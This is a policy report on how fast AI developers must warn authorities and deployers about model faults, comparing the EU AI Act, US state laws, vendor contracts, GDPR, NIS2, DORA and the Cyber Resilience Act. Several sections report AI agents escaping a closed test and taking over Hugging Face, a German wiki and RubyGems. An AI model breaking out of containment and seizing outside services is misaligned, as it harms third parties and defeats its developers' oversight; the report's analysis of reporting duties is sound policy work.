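The Act's rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since August 2025. They add duties for the most capable of these models, which the Act treats as posing a "systemic risk". Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's power to enforce the rules.

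Under Article 53, developers must give technical information to companies that build systems on their models and keep it up to date. The information must let those companies understand what the model can do and where its limits are. If a developer discovers that its model is unreliable on drug doses, it arguably has to correct this information. But Article 53 does not require an alert, so the correction gives the software company some protection only if somebody there notices that the document has changed. The hospital is not entitled to the document, because it builds nothing on the model.

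Article 55 adds a duty for developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They must report "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which notes that the Commission has published a template for the reports. Developers of less capable general-purpose models have no such duty. CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) adds that the Act does not require those developers and the companies that build on or use their models to tell each other about serious incidents. A hospital tool may well run on one of these smaller, cheaper models.

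The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. It specifies "without undue delay" in days. These incident deadlines appear in its chapter on safety and security, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

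| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report to the authorities |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A developer must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause. Its first report must give the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence connecting the model to the incident. It must also describe the developer's response and anything it recommends that the authorities do. The developer can provide the root cause analysis and any related near misses later. It must update the authorities at least every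 four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days.

Much of the content of these staged reports would also be useful to a deployer such as a hospital, which needs to know which model is involved, when the trouble began and what the developer is doing about it. But the Code directs all of the reports to the AI Office and national authorities. A developer must prepare recommendations for officials within days but has no matching duty to prepare any for the businesses running the model.

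Under the incident rules, companies further down the supply chain are mainly sources of information. Developers must make it easier for these companies to report incidents by telling them about any direct channels to the developer or the authorities. The chapter also notes that cooperation with them may involve agreements to share information, but does not state what the agreements should contain. The Code's separate chapter on transparency gives developers up to 14 days to answer a request for additional information from a company that builds on their model. A software company could use this if it already suspects a fault, but otherwise it will not know to ask.

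According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), a business that builds a system on another company's model can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2) if it thinks the model's developer has broken these rules. Anyone can use the AI Office's complaints tool, but the tool does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers, so a hospital that merely uses the finished system would have to persuade its software supplier to complain. The developer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

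### Would the next escaped model count?

OpenAI told the European authorities about the breach at Hugging Face, but it is unclear whether another developer would have to report a similar one. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians argue in Lawfare that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The main difficulty is that serious failures can now happen before a model is on sale.

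Article 55 applies once a developer has placed a model on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack mainly to an internal research model it had never released. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. MLex (2026) notes that this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that it is unclear how to treat a model that escaped from a closed test.

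The Commission takes the broader view. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that legal experts doubt this reading, and that the Commission has so far only asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information and has not found that either broke the law.

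The official's reading makes sense as policy, because an outside victim suffers the same damage whether or not the model is on sale, but it is harder to reconcile with a duty that begins when a model goes on the market. The Hugging Face case was easier than some future cases will be, because the agents ran on a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as the unreleased one. If the next incident involves only a model that no customer has used, the developer will have a stronger argument that it has no duty to the AI Office.

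OpenAI's other incidents show how unsettled the practice is. According to The Next Web, the company filed a formal report on its agents' takeover of the German wiki. It did not file one on an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*), adding that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv also notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before the duty to report applies. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the companies themselves decide how, when and what to report after such escapes.

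This dispute matters to deployers even if they don't use the model that escaped. A business that had built a product on GPT-5.6 Sol would want to know that agents running partly on that model had broken out of a closed test, because the business might have given its own copy access to email or payments. The exemption for testing determines whether OpenAI must tell the AI Office, but in either case neither Article 55 nor the Code would require OpenAI to tell that business.

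### What the contracts promise

Where no law requires a warning, a deployer can still rely on its contract. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all publish standard terms for business customers and a data-processing agreement that covers any personal data the customer sends. In the versions current in 2025, each company promised to notify customers of a personal-data breach without undue delay. They did so because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires it of any company that handles personal data on another's behalf.

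These clauses apply when data is leaked, lost or accessed without permission. If an intruder copied patient letters from the developer's servers, the developer would have to tell its customer, the software company, which would have to tell the hospital. If the developer's model began to recommend dangerous doses, the clauses would not apply, because no personal data would have been exposed. Theft of the model's weights would not trigger them either, unless the thief also took customers' data.

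The companies also give notice before they retire a model. Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days under its 2025 policy. Microsoft promised at least 60 days for generally available OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, and 30 days for preview versions. OpenAI and Google published lists of models with planned shutdown dates. Sixty days is enough for a software company to test a replacement and for a hospital to review it. These notices show that developers can reach their direct customers and know that switching models takes time.

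Developers can easily give notice of a planned retirement, however, because they choose the date. Standard terms generally let the developer suspend a service at once for security or legal reasons, and the Fable 5 shutdown left customers little time to prepare. Guaranteeing 60 days' notice in an emergency would be undesirable, since a dangerous model would have to stay available for two months. Deployers lack a separate promise that, in an emergency, the developer will quickly tell them what is wrong and which other models share the fault.

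None of the four companies appears to make such a promise in its standard terms. Instead, they tend to use those terms to put the risk on the customer, by warning that answers may be wrong and making the customer responsible for checking them. That is reasonable for the ordinary mistakes every language model makes, but less so when the developer has found a specific fault that the customer has no means of discovering.

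A large hospital group or bank may be able to negotiate a better clause, and some may have done so in contracts that are not public. Smaller customers usually have to accept the standard terms. Every contract along the supply chain would also need the clause. If the developer promised to warn the cloud company within a day, but the cloud company had promised the software company nothing, the warning could stop at the cloud company. The hospital, whose contract is with the software company, might then never receive it.

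### Where deployers have a right to be told

| Source of the duty | Who must tell whom | Time limit | Status in late 2026 | Must anyone warn deployers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer to state authorities | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | In force | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer to state authorities | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Starts 1 January 2027 | No, though the state could add publication rules |
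| Illinois Act | Developer to state authorities | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer to the Department of Commerce | 72 hours | Bill | No |
| Colorado AI Act, as enacted in 2024 | Developer to the attorney general and known deployers | 90 days at most | Start postponed to June 2026 at the earliest | Yes, about discrimination only |
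| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | Little effect until the high-risk rules apply | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer to provider, then to others including authorities | "Immediately"; 24 hours in draft guidance | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 | No; the deployer gives the warning |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Provider of a high-risk system to distributors and deployers | No number of hours | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, about corrective action |
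| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Model developer to companies that build on the model | Information kept up to date | In force | No alert; updated documents for builders only |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developer of a systemic-risk model to authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | In force; the Code is voluntary | No |
| Data-processing agreements | Developer to its direct customer | "Without undue delay" | In use | Yes, about personal-data breaches only |
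| Model retirement policies | Developer to its direct customer | At least 60 days at Anthropic and for most models at Microsoft, as of 2025 | In use | Yes, about planned retirement only |

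## Why set a fixed number of hours, and why 72?

Article 20 of the EU AI Act and the data-breach clauses in developers' contracts do not specify a number of hours. Flexible wording such as "without undue delay" suits a range of faults, since deployers should hear about a simple one the same afternoon, while a subtle one may justify a week of tests. But the developer's own staff decide how much delay is "due", and outsiders can rarely check their judgement until long afterwards.

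### Why a developer may wait too long

Suppose a developer suspects that its model miscalculates drug doses for children. If it warns its customers and turns out to be wrong, it suffers all of the embarrassment and may lose some customers to a rival. If it stays quiet while it runs more tests and the fault is real, most of the harm falls on hospitals and their patients. So even an honest developer has a reason to keep testing for longer than the hospitals would want.

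Economists have studied the same problem in software. When someone privately reports a security flaw to the company that makes a program (the vendor), the vendor often gets a protected period to write a patch before the flaw becomes public. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a planner who sets the length of this period in the public interest and a vendor who decides when to release the patch.

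Let C(t) be the vendor's cost of having a patch ready after t days, which falls as t grows because rushed work is expensive. Let L(t) be users' losses from attacks in the meantime, which rise with t. The best t for society minimises C(t) + L(t). But the vendor bears only a fraction λ of users' losses, through lost sales and reputation, so it minimises C(t) + λL(t) instead. It waits as long as another day saves it more than λ times that day's harm, so a smaller λ means a later patch.

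The planner remedies this by shortening the protected period. Arora, Telang and Xu also found that a longer period doesn't always produce a better patch, and that the planner can shorten it further when some users have a workaround. A hospital with a fallback is in roughly the same position as those users.

A fixed number also makes lateness easy to prove, because a regulator would need only the dates when the 72 hours began and when the notice was sent. OpenAI attributed its delay in the Medicare case to validating the facts. If the duty were to act "without undue delay", a regulator would have to show that some of this validation was unnecessary, and it would depend on OpenAI's own engineers for most of the evidence.

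With a fixed number of hours, a company doesn't have to argue about when to send the notice every time it finds a problem. Engineers want another test, lawyers worry about admitting fault, and the sales team doesn't want to alarm a large customer. They can still disagree about what to write, but they know when it has to go out. They can also rehearse, which is hard with a phrase like "undue delay". CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, advises researchers and vendors to declare their timing policies in advance because this reduces uncertainty on both sides.

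### What deadlines did for software patches

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) tested whether public disclosure of a flaw makes vendors release patches faster. The study combined data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus on when flaws became public and when patches appeared. Disclosure multiplied the instantaneous probability of a patch (the chance that one appears now, if none has yet) by nearly 2.5. If that chance were the same every day, multiplying it by 2.5 would cut an average wait of 100 days to 40. Vendors were also more responsive to severe flaws, and slower to respond to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed.

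The Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyses the study's data and estimates a smaller effect. It reports that patches took about 35% longer when only the vendor knew of the flaw, and about 13% longer for severe flaws. The post describes its model's fit as very poor, and it may also misread the result. In this type of model, a positive coefficient means that patches arrive sooner, so if the post describes its main variable correctly, the 35% means that patches came sooner when only the vendor knew. Either the description or the conclusion is the wrong way round, so the post is a weak reason to revise the original estimate.

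*Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?* (McQueen, Wright and Wellman, 2011) studied a real deadline rather than publicity alone. The Zero Day Initiative buys reports of flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors. On 4 August 2010 it announced that vendors would have six months, about 182 days, before it published a flaw, whether or not there was a patch. The paper compared flaws that vendors learned of during the 87 days after the announcement with flaws from an 87-day period that began in November 2009.

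| | Before the deadline | After the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws compared | 56 | 81 |
| Median lifespan of a flaw | 190 days | 118 days |
| Share that outlasted six months | 51.8% | 25.9% |
| Flaws announced without a patch | 1 | 12 |

If the deadline had made no difference, a drop in slow patches this large would occur by chance only slightly more than once in a thousand times. But the deadline also put users at risk, because 12 flaws were made public before anyone could patch them, and attackers could read about them. The comparison has no control group, and Google and the security company Rapid7 announced their own deadlines in 2010, so vendors may have been responding to those as well.

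According to *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*, the Zero Day Initiative later used its records of past disclosures and patches to cut its limit from 180 days to 120, which helped reduce vendors' overall time to fix flaws. Although this is the organisation's account of its own policy, starting with a limit that most companies can meet, recording what happens and then tightening it is a good way for anyone to choose a number.

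These results only partly apply to AI warnings. The Zero Day Initiative already knew about each flaw and could publish it the day the deadline passed, so a vendor gained nothing by keeping quiet. When a developer finds a fault in its own model, often nobody else knows, and a regulator can punish only the delays it discovers. The software deadlines also ran for months and covered the work of writing a patch, whereas a notice only has to be written and sent. The studies are decent evidence that companies speed up when an outsider can enforce a date, but they can't show whether a notice should be due in one day or three.

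### Errors, empty notices and the 71st hour

A short deadline makes the developer write before it understands the fault. It might name the wrong version of the model, and a hospital that trusted the notice might then switch to an older version with the same fault. If the developer corrected the notice two days later, the hospital would have to change models a second time in a week, and its staff would be less inclined to believe the next warning. Software patches that don't work cause similar problems. The Zero Day Initiative complains that incomplete patches leave businesses unable to estimate their risk and make them pay to install the same fix again. Sending the notice in stages reduces the danger of misleading deployers, provided the early warning separates what the developer has observed from what it suspects.

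A fixed deadline can also be wrong for a particular case. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in popular software, held every vendor to 90 days. Lemos (2015) reported in eWeek that in January 2015 the team, for the second time, published a flaw in Microsoft's software before Microsoft had patched it, and did the same to Apple less than two weeks later. Google argued that a uniform deadline would improve security overall. CERT/CC is more flexible. It holds that events sometimes justify breaking the timetable a vendor and a researcher have agreed, because attackers won't follow it. For AI warnings, that would mean writing sooner if people are already exploiting the fault, and perhaps later if the warning would have to be public and would teach attackers a new trick.

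A developer could also treat the deadline as a box-ticking exercise and send an email saying only that it is looking into unexpected behaviour in some of its products. That would meet any deadline, but a hospital using the model would learn nothing from it. If such emails arrived every week, the hospital would stop reading them. A deadline without any rule on content may therefore leave deployers worse off than a slower but more informative system.

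Critics also fear that developers will treat the maximum as the norm, so that one certain of the danger after five hours will wait until the 71st to send its notice. McQueen and colleagues report somewhat reassuring figures: after the six-month deadline took effect, the median flaw lasted 118 days, so vendors did not simply use all the time they had. An AI developer that dreads the publicity might still delay. The rule can discourage this by requiring notice immediately and in any case within 72 hours, so that an unexplained wait is a breach even if the notice arrives within the limit.

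A fixed deadline can also go out of date. According to Rapid7 figures in CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026), the mean time before attackers exploited a newly published flaw fell from 61 days to 28.5 in a year. A private organisation can change its deadline in a blog post, but a deadline in a statute stays the same until legislators amend it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that thresholds in AI policy come with a mechanism for updating them. The recommendation concerns thresholds such as a model's computing power or number of users, but it applies equally well to deadlines.

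### How 72 hours became familiar

In Europe, the time limit for reporting a personal-data breach began as 24 hours. An early draft of what became the GDPR, reproduced in *Proposed EC regulations require breach notification within 24 hours* (2011), required companies to notify the authority, "as a rule", within 24 hours of establishing that a breach had happened. The European Commission adopted its formal proposal on 25 January 2012, according to the EDPS (2012), the EU's data protection supervisor. The proposal kept the 24-hour limit but let companies take longer if they explained why, as ITPro's *EU proposes radical data protection refresh* reported.

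The Commission was also drafting breach rules for telephone and internet companies. In 2012 the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities, advised that the telecom draft should be read alongside the wider law. The final telecom rules, Regulation 611/2013, required companies to report a breach within 24 hours where feasible. A company that lacked the full facts had up to three more days to complete its report. When the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, the general limit for reporting to the authority had become 72 hours, also "where feasible".

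New York's financial regulator gave banks and insurers 72 hours to report serious cybersecurity events in a rule that took effect in March 2017. In 2021, a bill from leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed a 24-hour limit so that the government could warn other likely victims while an attack was still spreading. Business groups preferred 72 hours because a company often can't tell after one day what has happened to it, and officials would get too many mistaken reports to handle. The 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents set a limit of 72 hours for most attacks and 24 hours for ransom payments.

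In Brussels and Washington, 72 hours was looser than the original proposal. In New York's RAISE Act, legislators negotiated the limit down from the governor's 15 days. Because negotiators reached 72 hours from both stricter and looser proposals, it looks more like a compromise than a measured figure, although some of them may have had data on how long investigations take. The compromise is practical, because a company that discovers a problem at six on a Friday evening has until six on Monday evening, which includes one ordinary working day with the lawyers and senior engineers in the building.

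Software deadlines had similar origins. McQueen and colleagues list grace periods of 45, 60 and 182 days from different organisations, and note that none of the researchers behind the new deadlines of 2010 gave verifiable quantitative evidence for their choice. Only about 17% of 473 flaws in the Zero Day Initiative's records had lasted less than 60 days, so a 60-day deadline required most vendors to work far faster than they had before.

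In the European drafts, the 24-hour limit applied only to the report to the authority. A company that handled data for another had to alert its customer "immediately", and the individuals whose data had leaked were to be told "without undue delay". The number therefore came from a duty to inform officials, who need the facts to supervise. A deployer such as a hospital needs them to decide whether to stop using a prescription check, and it may need them sooner, even if they are less complete.

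### Hours in proposals for AI

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a stricter limit than most of the new American laws. Developers of the most capable models would notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering an incident. Ortega presents this as a balance between the developer's need for time to consult experts and decide whether an event counts as an incident, and the agency's possible need to organise a response before the harm spreads. The first message would briefly cover the events that led up to the incident, its effects and the developer's response.

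The argument for 24 hours is mainly an analogy with industries where an accident could kill thousands. American laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment. Nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours, depending on severity, and airlines must notify accident investigators immediately. The analogy is reasonable about the stakes but weaker about how quickly staff can recognise trouble, because nuclear operators work from a list of specific events, such as the emergency cooling system switching on, and AI developers have no comparable list.

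Ortega proposes a test for what counts as an incident. Before releasing a model, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable danger. Any later event that weakened a claim in that document would be an incident. For example, if the developer had claimed that its model could not help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, and then found somebody using it for guidance on attacking an electricity substation, it would have to report this. Staff would compare the event with a written claim instead of debating whether it could plausibly lead to disaster, which might save many of the 24 hours.

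Ortega concedes that developers would be tempted to claim as little as possible, and suggests that the agency could review the documents before release. The proposal concerns only extreme threats to national security, so it would not cover wrong drug doses for children. It also would not require the developer to tell its deployers anything, though the agency could contact some of them itself, for example to coordinate electricity companies after an attack on the grid.

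Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, uses 72 hours differently, as a timetable for the whole response. Xiyue describes the forum post, published on 5 August 2026, as an early-stage proposal meant to attract criticism. In the first six hours, the developer secures its logs, records which versions were running and, where possible, pauses access to the affected part of the model. From then until hour 24, it tests competing explanations and writes a preliminary report, while an independent evaluator checks its work. On the second day, outside experts assess the consequences and officials decide what to do, which may include warning other AI companies or giving technical details to the people who maintain vulnerable software. Communication with the public comes on the third day.

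Xiyue offers no evidence that these tasks take 72 hours, but the timetable does show how that time might be used. The investigation is sensible, but it serves deployers badly because it makes no separate provision for them. A hospital could lose access in the first six hours and get no explanation until day three, at the same time as journalists. Xiyue's preliminary report, which ranks the possible explanations and gives a confidence level for each, would be ready by the end of the first day. An abridged version would make a good early warning.

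### What a day of waiting costs

A made-up example helps show when a limit of 24 hours, 72 hours or 15 days would be best. A developer receives an alarm that has a 50% chance of being real. If the developer sends a notice about a false alarm, deployers waste $4 million switching models and checking records. Investigation rules out 20% of false alarms by day 1, 70% by day 3 and 95% by day 15. A real danger costs h million dollars a day until the developer sends the notice.

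With r as the share of false alarms ruled out by day d, the expected cost of sending the notice on day d, in millions, is

0.5 × h × d + 0.5 × (1 − r) × 4

The first part is the harm done while the developer waits, and the second is the waste from false alarms the developer hasn't yet caught. For a danger that costs $2 million a day, notice on day 3 costs $3 million in harm (0.5 × 2 × 3) and $0.6 million in waste (0.5 × 0.3 × 4), or $3.6 million in total.

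| Harm per day if the danger is real | Notice on day 1 | Notice on day 3 | Notice on day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | **$2.6 million** | $3.6 million | $15.1 million |
| $0.2 million | $1.7 million | **$0.9 million** | $1.6 million |
| $0.02 million | $1.61 million | $0.63 million | **$0.25 million** |

Each of the three limits is best for one of the three dangers. Day 3 is the best of these limits when the harm is between about $83,000 and $1 million a day. That wide range may be part of the appeal of 72 hours, but a fault in a hospital's prescription check could easily cause more harm than that, and a fault in a tool that writes advertisements could easily cause less.

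The same table shows why a developer left to choose for itself may wait too long. Suppose the developer would lose $4 million in business from a false alarm but bear only a tenth of the harm from a real danger. If the harm is $2 million a day, the developer bears $0.2 million a day, so the middle row gives its costs and it waits until day 3. If it bears only a hundredth, it waits until day 15, and the expected cost to deployers and their users rises from $2.6 million to $15.1 million.

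Earlier notices are also less reliable. With these figures, 44% of the notices sent on day 1 would be false alarms, against 23% on day 3 and about 5% on day 15. A false alarm would cost much less if a hospital responded to a first notice by having a pharmacist check each prescription instead of withdrawing its tool. If this cut the cost from $4 million to $0.4 million and still prevented the harm, sending notices on day 1 would be better than on day 3 for any danger that causes more than $100,000 of harm a day.

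The probability that an alarm is real matters as much as the dollar amounts. If only one alarm in ten were real, harm would have to reach $9 million a day before giving notice on day 1 was better than waiting until day 3. The example also assumes that harm accrues at a steady rate, that it stops as soon as the notice goes out, and that investigators never dismiss a real danger by mistake. Real cases will break all of these assumptions, but even after a good deal of adjustment, the best limit is shorter when harm accrues faster.

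This favours tiers over a single number, with perhaps a day for dangers to life or essential services, three days for most others and longer for slow, minor faults. But the developer would have to choose the tier while knowing little about how its customers use the model, and would have a reason to choose the slowest. A rule could deal with this by putting each case in the fastest tier until the developer has grounds to move it out.

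### Agents that finish in minutes

An agent with access to a hospital's email and records could leak or delete thousands of files in ten minutes. Even the attack on Hugging Face lasted only about three days, so a notice sent 72 hours after it began would have come too late to stop it.

When the damage happens within minutes, the formula above gives a sensible answer only if it counts harm across all deployers. Suppose that 100 hospitals run the same agent, and each day it goes wrong at one of them and does $2 million of damage within minutes. Harm across the group still accrues at $2 million a day, so notice on day 1 is again the cheapest of the three options. The warning comes too late for the first hospital, but the other 99 can still switch the agent off. If the formula counted only the first hospital, waiting would add no harm once the damage was done, and the developer might as well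 investigate for 15 days.

That first hospital can be protected only by controls already in place, such as a limit on how many records the agent may change without a person's approval, or a switch that lets the developer suspend the agent everywhere. Other industries have acted this quickly. Ortega recalls that American aviation authorities closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, long before anyone could have completed an investigation.

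Acting that fast means acting on suspicion, which the example suggests is worthwhile when a real fault would quickly cause costly damage. A developer that suspends an agent as soon as the alarm is raised has not ruled out a false alarm, so with the earlier figures the expected cost of suspending it needlessly is 0.5 × 4 = $2 million. If a real fault would cost $2 million an hour across all deployers, waiting one day to investigate brings the expected cost to $25.6 million.

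## How do cybersecurity rules set their deadlines?

Cybersecurity regulators faced the same choice between speed and certainty, and most now ask for several reports instead of one. A company sends a short warning within about a day, a fuller account within about three days and an explanation some weeks later. These deadlines apply to reports to an authority. Most of these rules also require the company to notify its customers, but they rarely set a limit in hours for that notice.

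### Data breaches under the GDPR

The GDPR divides responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A hospital that uses a software company's tool to draft patient letters is normally the controller. The software company is its processor, and the cloud company that the software company relies on is a further processor.

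If patient letters leak, the hospital must report the breach to its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. No report is needed if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. The hospital must explain any delay beyond 72 hours, and it can supply the details in phases.

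The processor only has to notify the controller "without undue delay", as in developers' standard contracts. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, recommends in its Guidelines 9/2022 that the processor notify the controller promptly and send further details as it learns them. The processor should not first assess the risk to the people whose data leaked, because that is the controller's job. Guidelines 07/2020 also recommend that the contract between them set a specific time limit, such as a number of hours, and name a contact. This is good advice, but a small customer can't make a large supplier follow it.

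The board generally treats a controller as aware of a processor's breach only when the processor reports it. That is fair to the hospital, which could not have reported a breach it knew nothing about. But it means the hospital's 72 hours start only after its suppliers have taken their own time to report.

Regulators punish late reporting. In 2021 the Dutch authority announced a €475,000 fine for Booking.com, which had reported a data breach 22 days after the deadline. The company learned on 13 January 2019 that criminals had obtained its customers' data. It told the affected customers three weeks later, on 4 February, and the regulator on 7 February.

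In Twitter's case, the delay arose between the American parent, which processed the data, and its Irish subsidiary, which was the controller. The parent's staff recognised by 3 January 2019 that a software bug might be a reportable breach, but because of an internal mistake the subsidiary's data protection officer did not hear of it until 7 January. The subsidiary reported it the next day. Ireland's Data Protection Commission decided that the subsidiary should have known by 3 January at the latest, and fined it €450,000 in December 2020. A subsidiary can reasonably be expected to have a working arrangement with its parent, but a hospital has much less influence over a cloud company with which it has no contract.

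Some customers have waited much longer than this. Blackbaud, an American company that supplies fundraising software to charities, schools and hospitals, discovered an intruder in May 2020 and told its customers on 16 July. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission complained about the two-month delay and alleged that the notice had wrongly told customers they didn't need to do anything. These cases show that authorities can prove and punish long delays, but they don't show what share of companies meet the deadline.

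### From 72 hours to 96?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to extend the GDPR's 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and to raise the threshold so that controllers report only breaches likely to create a high risk for the people affected. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported both changes in February 2026, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. National governments agreed their position on 21 October, and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that it keeps both changes. Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot begin until the Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The limit remains 72 hours until those negotiations produce a law.

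The extra day would probably matter less than the higher threshold. A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) expects 96 hours to make "very little difference" for most companies, because their first reports will be very general and the details come later. Under the higher threshold, some breaches would no longer need a report at all, such as one that created a moderate risk for patients.

Neither change would set a deadline in hours for the processor. A hospital could have four days to inform its authority while its software supplier has no fixed deadline for informing the hospital.

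### Essential services and banks in Europe

NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, covers cloud companies and operators of essential services, such as electricity companies and hospitals. As a directive, it takes effect through national laws, which EU countries were supposed to have in place by October 2024. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 countries that they had not finished putting those laws in place.

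Article 23 of NIS2 requires companies to report a significant incident in three stages. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, the company sends an early warning to the national response team or another authority. At this stage it only has to state whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends an initial assessment of how severe the incident is. Within a month of that assessment, it sends a final report with the likely root cause and the measures taken. If the incident is still going on then, the company sends a progress report instead, and sends the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

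The authority also has a deadline. Where possible, it must reply within 24 hours of receiving the early warning, with initial feedback and, if the company asks, advice on what to do. A company with little security expertise therefore benefits from reporting early.

The same article requires companies to give customers two kinds of notice "without undue delay". Where appropriate, a company must notify them of a significant incident that is likely to disrupt its service. It must also tell customers who may be affected by a significant cyber threat how they can protect themselves. The second duty is unusual because it can apply before anything has gone wrong. A developer that finds a dangerous weakness in its model is in much the same position, since it can describe the danger and a precaution before it knows of any victim.

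The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025, has the shortest deadline. A bank must report a major incident to its supervisor within four hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If the bank notices a failure at 09:00 and classifies it as major at 14:00, the report is due at 18:00. If classification takes more than 24 hours, the report is due four hours after the classification. A second report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final one within a month of the second.

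A four-hour deadline is feasible partly because the bank has detailed criteria for what counts as a major incident, such as the number of clients affected and the length of the interruption. Without such criteria, a similar deadline for AI developers might only shift the delay to deciding whether a problem is major.

When a major incident affects clients' financial interests, the bank must inform them "without undue delay as soon as they become aware of it". That is firmer than most such duties, but it sets no specific time limit. DORA also requires a bank's contract with any technology supplier that supports a critical or important function to include reporting duties. Under these, the supplier must notify the bank of any development that might materially affect its ability to provide the service effectively. A bank that relies on a hosted AI model for such a function could use this requirement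 to negotiate a warning clause. Withdrawal of the model would clearly be such a development, but if the model still answers every request and only some answers are wrong, the developer could argue that it is still providing the service.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) fits an AI developer's position more closely than NIS2 or DORA, because it applies to the manufacturer of a product whose flaw endangers somebody else's systems. NIS2 and DORA mainly apply to the organisation whose own systems fail. The CRA covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, from smartwatches to computer programs. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market by then.

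Suppose attackers are breaking into hospitals through a flaw in a brand of remote-access software. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of this, the manufacturer must send an early warning to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national computer security incident response team, usually the one in the manufacturer's home country. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the manufacturer only has to say that it is dealing with a reportable event and list the countries where the product is available.

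Article 14 requires a second report within 72 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware of the exploited flaw. This report must give general information about the product, the flaw and the attack, and describe what the manufacturer has done and what users can do. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available. It covers the flaw's severity and impact, the details of the update and anything known about the attackers.

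For a severe incident, the final report is instead due one month after the 72-hour report. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) gives the example of an attacker compromising the channel a manufacturer uses to send out security updates.

The 14-day limit starts when a fix is available, so a manufacturer that finds no fix has no deadline for its final report, though the response team can ask for an interim one. This matters for AI because developers can often reduce a weakness such as prompt injection without eliminating it. The CRA handles this fairly well by counting a mitigating measure as a fix, so a filter that blocked most attacks would be enough to start the 14 days.

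#### What the users hear

Article 14(8) requires the manufacturer to inform the affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the flaw and any steps they can take. The table of deadlines in Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* lists only "After becoming aware" for users. The manufacturer must tell officials within 72 hours what users can do to protect themselves, but has no fixed deadline for telling the users.

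There are reasonable arguments for the difference. A manufacturer of home routers doesn't know who owns them, so warning its users in effect means warning the public, including attackers who haven't yet heard of the flaw. Waiting a few days for a patch may be wise. The Act allows delays even in sharing information between officials. The response team that receives a report normally passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is available, but it can delay this on justified security grounds, and in particularly exceptional cases ENISA at first receives only an outline.

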